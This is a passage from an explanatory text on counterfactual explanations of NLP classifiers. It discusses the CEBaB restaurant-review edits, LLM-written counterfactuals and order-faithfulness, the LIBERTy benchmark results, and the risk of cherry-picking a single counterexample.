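Researchers can measure how an edit to a text affects a classifier alongside how it affects people. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint and leave the remarks about the waiter alone. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people judged each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

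Another way to handle differences that occur together is to treat them as a change in one aspect of the text. The edits often changed many words, but for 99% of the edits, a majority of the judges agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of "better service" without separating the words that express it.

They measured how much each improvement from negative to positive raised the human ratings, and how much it raised the ratings predicted by a classifier based on BERT:

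| Aspect improved | Human ratings | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues regard the two columns as well aligned, and the aspects are in the same order in both. But the classifier responded to service about 45% more strongly than people did. A perfectly accurate explanation of the classifier would give the effect of service as +1.42. A restaurant owner who took this as the effect on readers' ratings would overestimate it by almost half a star.

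The researchers used the same data to test explanation methods, comparing the actual change in the classifier's output for each pair of reviews with the change a method predicted. They tested six published methods that estimate the effects of such concepts, along with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the aspects that the edited version should have, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. It did best overall, and only two of the published methods matched it on any measure.

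None of the methods was xspells or closely similar to it, so the result can't be used to rank exemplar methods. It does show that a well-matched real text can be very informative about a classifier. xspells selects its examples by distance in a latent space and doesn't try to keep all but one aspect of the text the same.

### Whether rewritten texts measure the right effect

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead of crowd workers, instructing it to change one concept and hold fixed any others that could distort the comparison. They also proposed a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness. If a method ranks one change above another, the higher-ranked change must have the larger true average effect on the classifier. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals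 meet this requirement, assuming the approximate texts match, on average, what a real change in the concept would have produced. They also proved that methods that only analyse observed data can get the order wrong. On the restaurant reviews, the language model's rewrites gave the best explanations.

That success did not carry over to a harder test. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets whose causal relations the researchers specified. In their dataset of job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence how qualified a candidate is. GPT-4o wrote a personal statement from each set of values. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one value, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same fictional author and outline. Two more datasets cover nurses'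 risk of violence at work and diseases described in forum posts.

The tests covered explanations of five classifiers. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness here is the share of comparisons in which a method got the order right.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
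| The best method that finds a matching text | 0.34 | 0.74 |

An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about chance level. Toker and colleagues argue that rewrites scored well on the restaurant reviews because the reference texts were also edits, which gave an advantage to methods that imitate human editors. In the new datasets, changing gender also changes other parts of the text, according to rules the language model has no access to.

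Part of the gap comes from the question being asked. A small edit is the right way to learn how b responds to the word "she" in an otherwise unchanged application, but it leaves too much unchanged to show how b's output would differ had the applicant been a woman all along. The test also favours matching, because the candidate texts come from the same process as the reference texts.

The datasets also show how far a model's predictions can depart from the facts behind its inputs. For the applications, Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible labels. Changing the applicant's age moved the true probabilities by 0.91, but GPT-4o's predictions by only 0.36. The researchers attribute the weak response to training meant to reduce bias. An explanation that age mattered little to GPT-4o's decisions could therefore be correct, even though age had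 a large effect on the outcome in that artificial world.

### Several true answers

A single input can have many equally good counterexamples. In LORE's worked example, the tree would grant the young clerk a loan if the clerk had an income above 900 or another kind of job. Suppose b would also grant the loan in both cases. The two counterexamples are compatible, although they seem to give different reasons. The refusal depended on the low income and the job together, so changing either was enough to reverse it.

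Showing only one counterexample can mislead. A loan applicant who sees only the income that would have been enough won't learn that people with other jobs get the loan on the applicant's current income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that are better by an agreed standard. Many programs make cherry-picking easy, because a different random seed or a small change in the settings can produce a very different counterexample. A bank could rerun the search until it found one that didn't involve the applicant's job.

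Showing several varied counterexamples, as xspells does, makes omissions less likely, but someone still has to decide how many to show and what counts as varied. Freiesleben considers this an open question. An applicant who suspects a particular feature can more directly ask the bank to change that feature, first alone and then together with others, and report b's labels.
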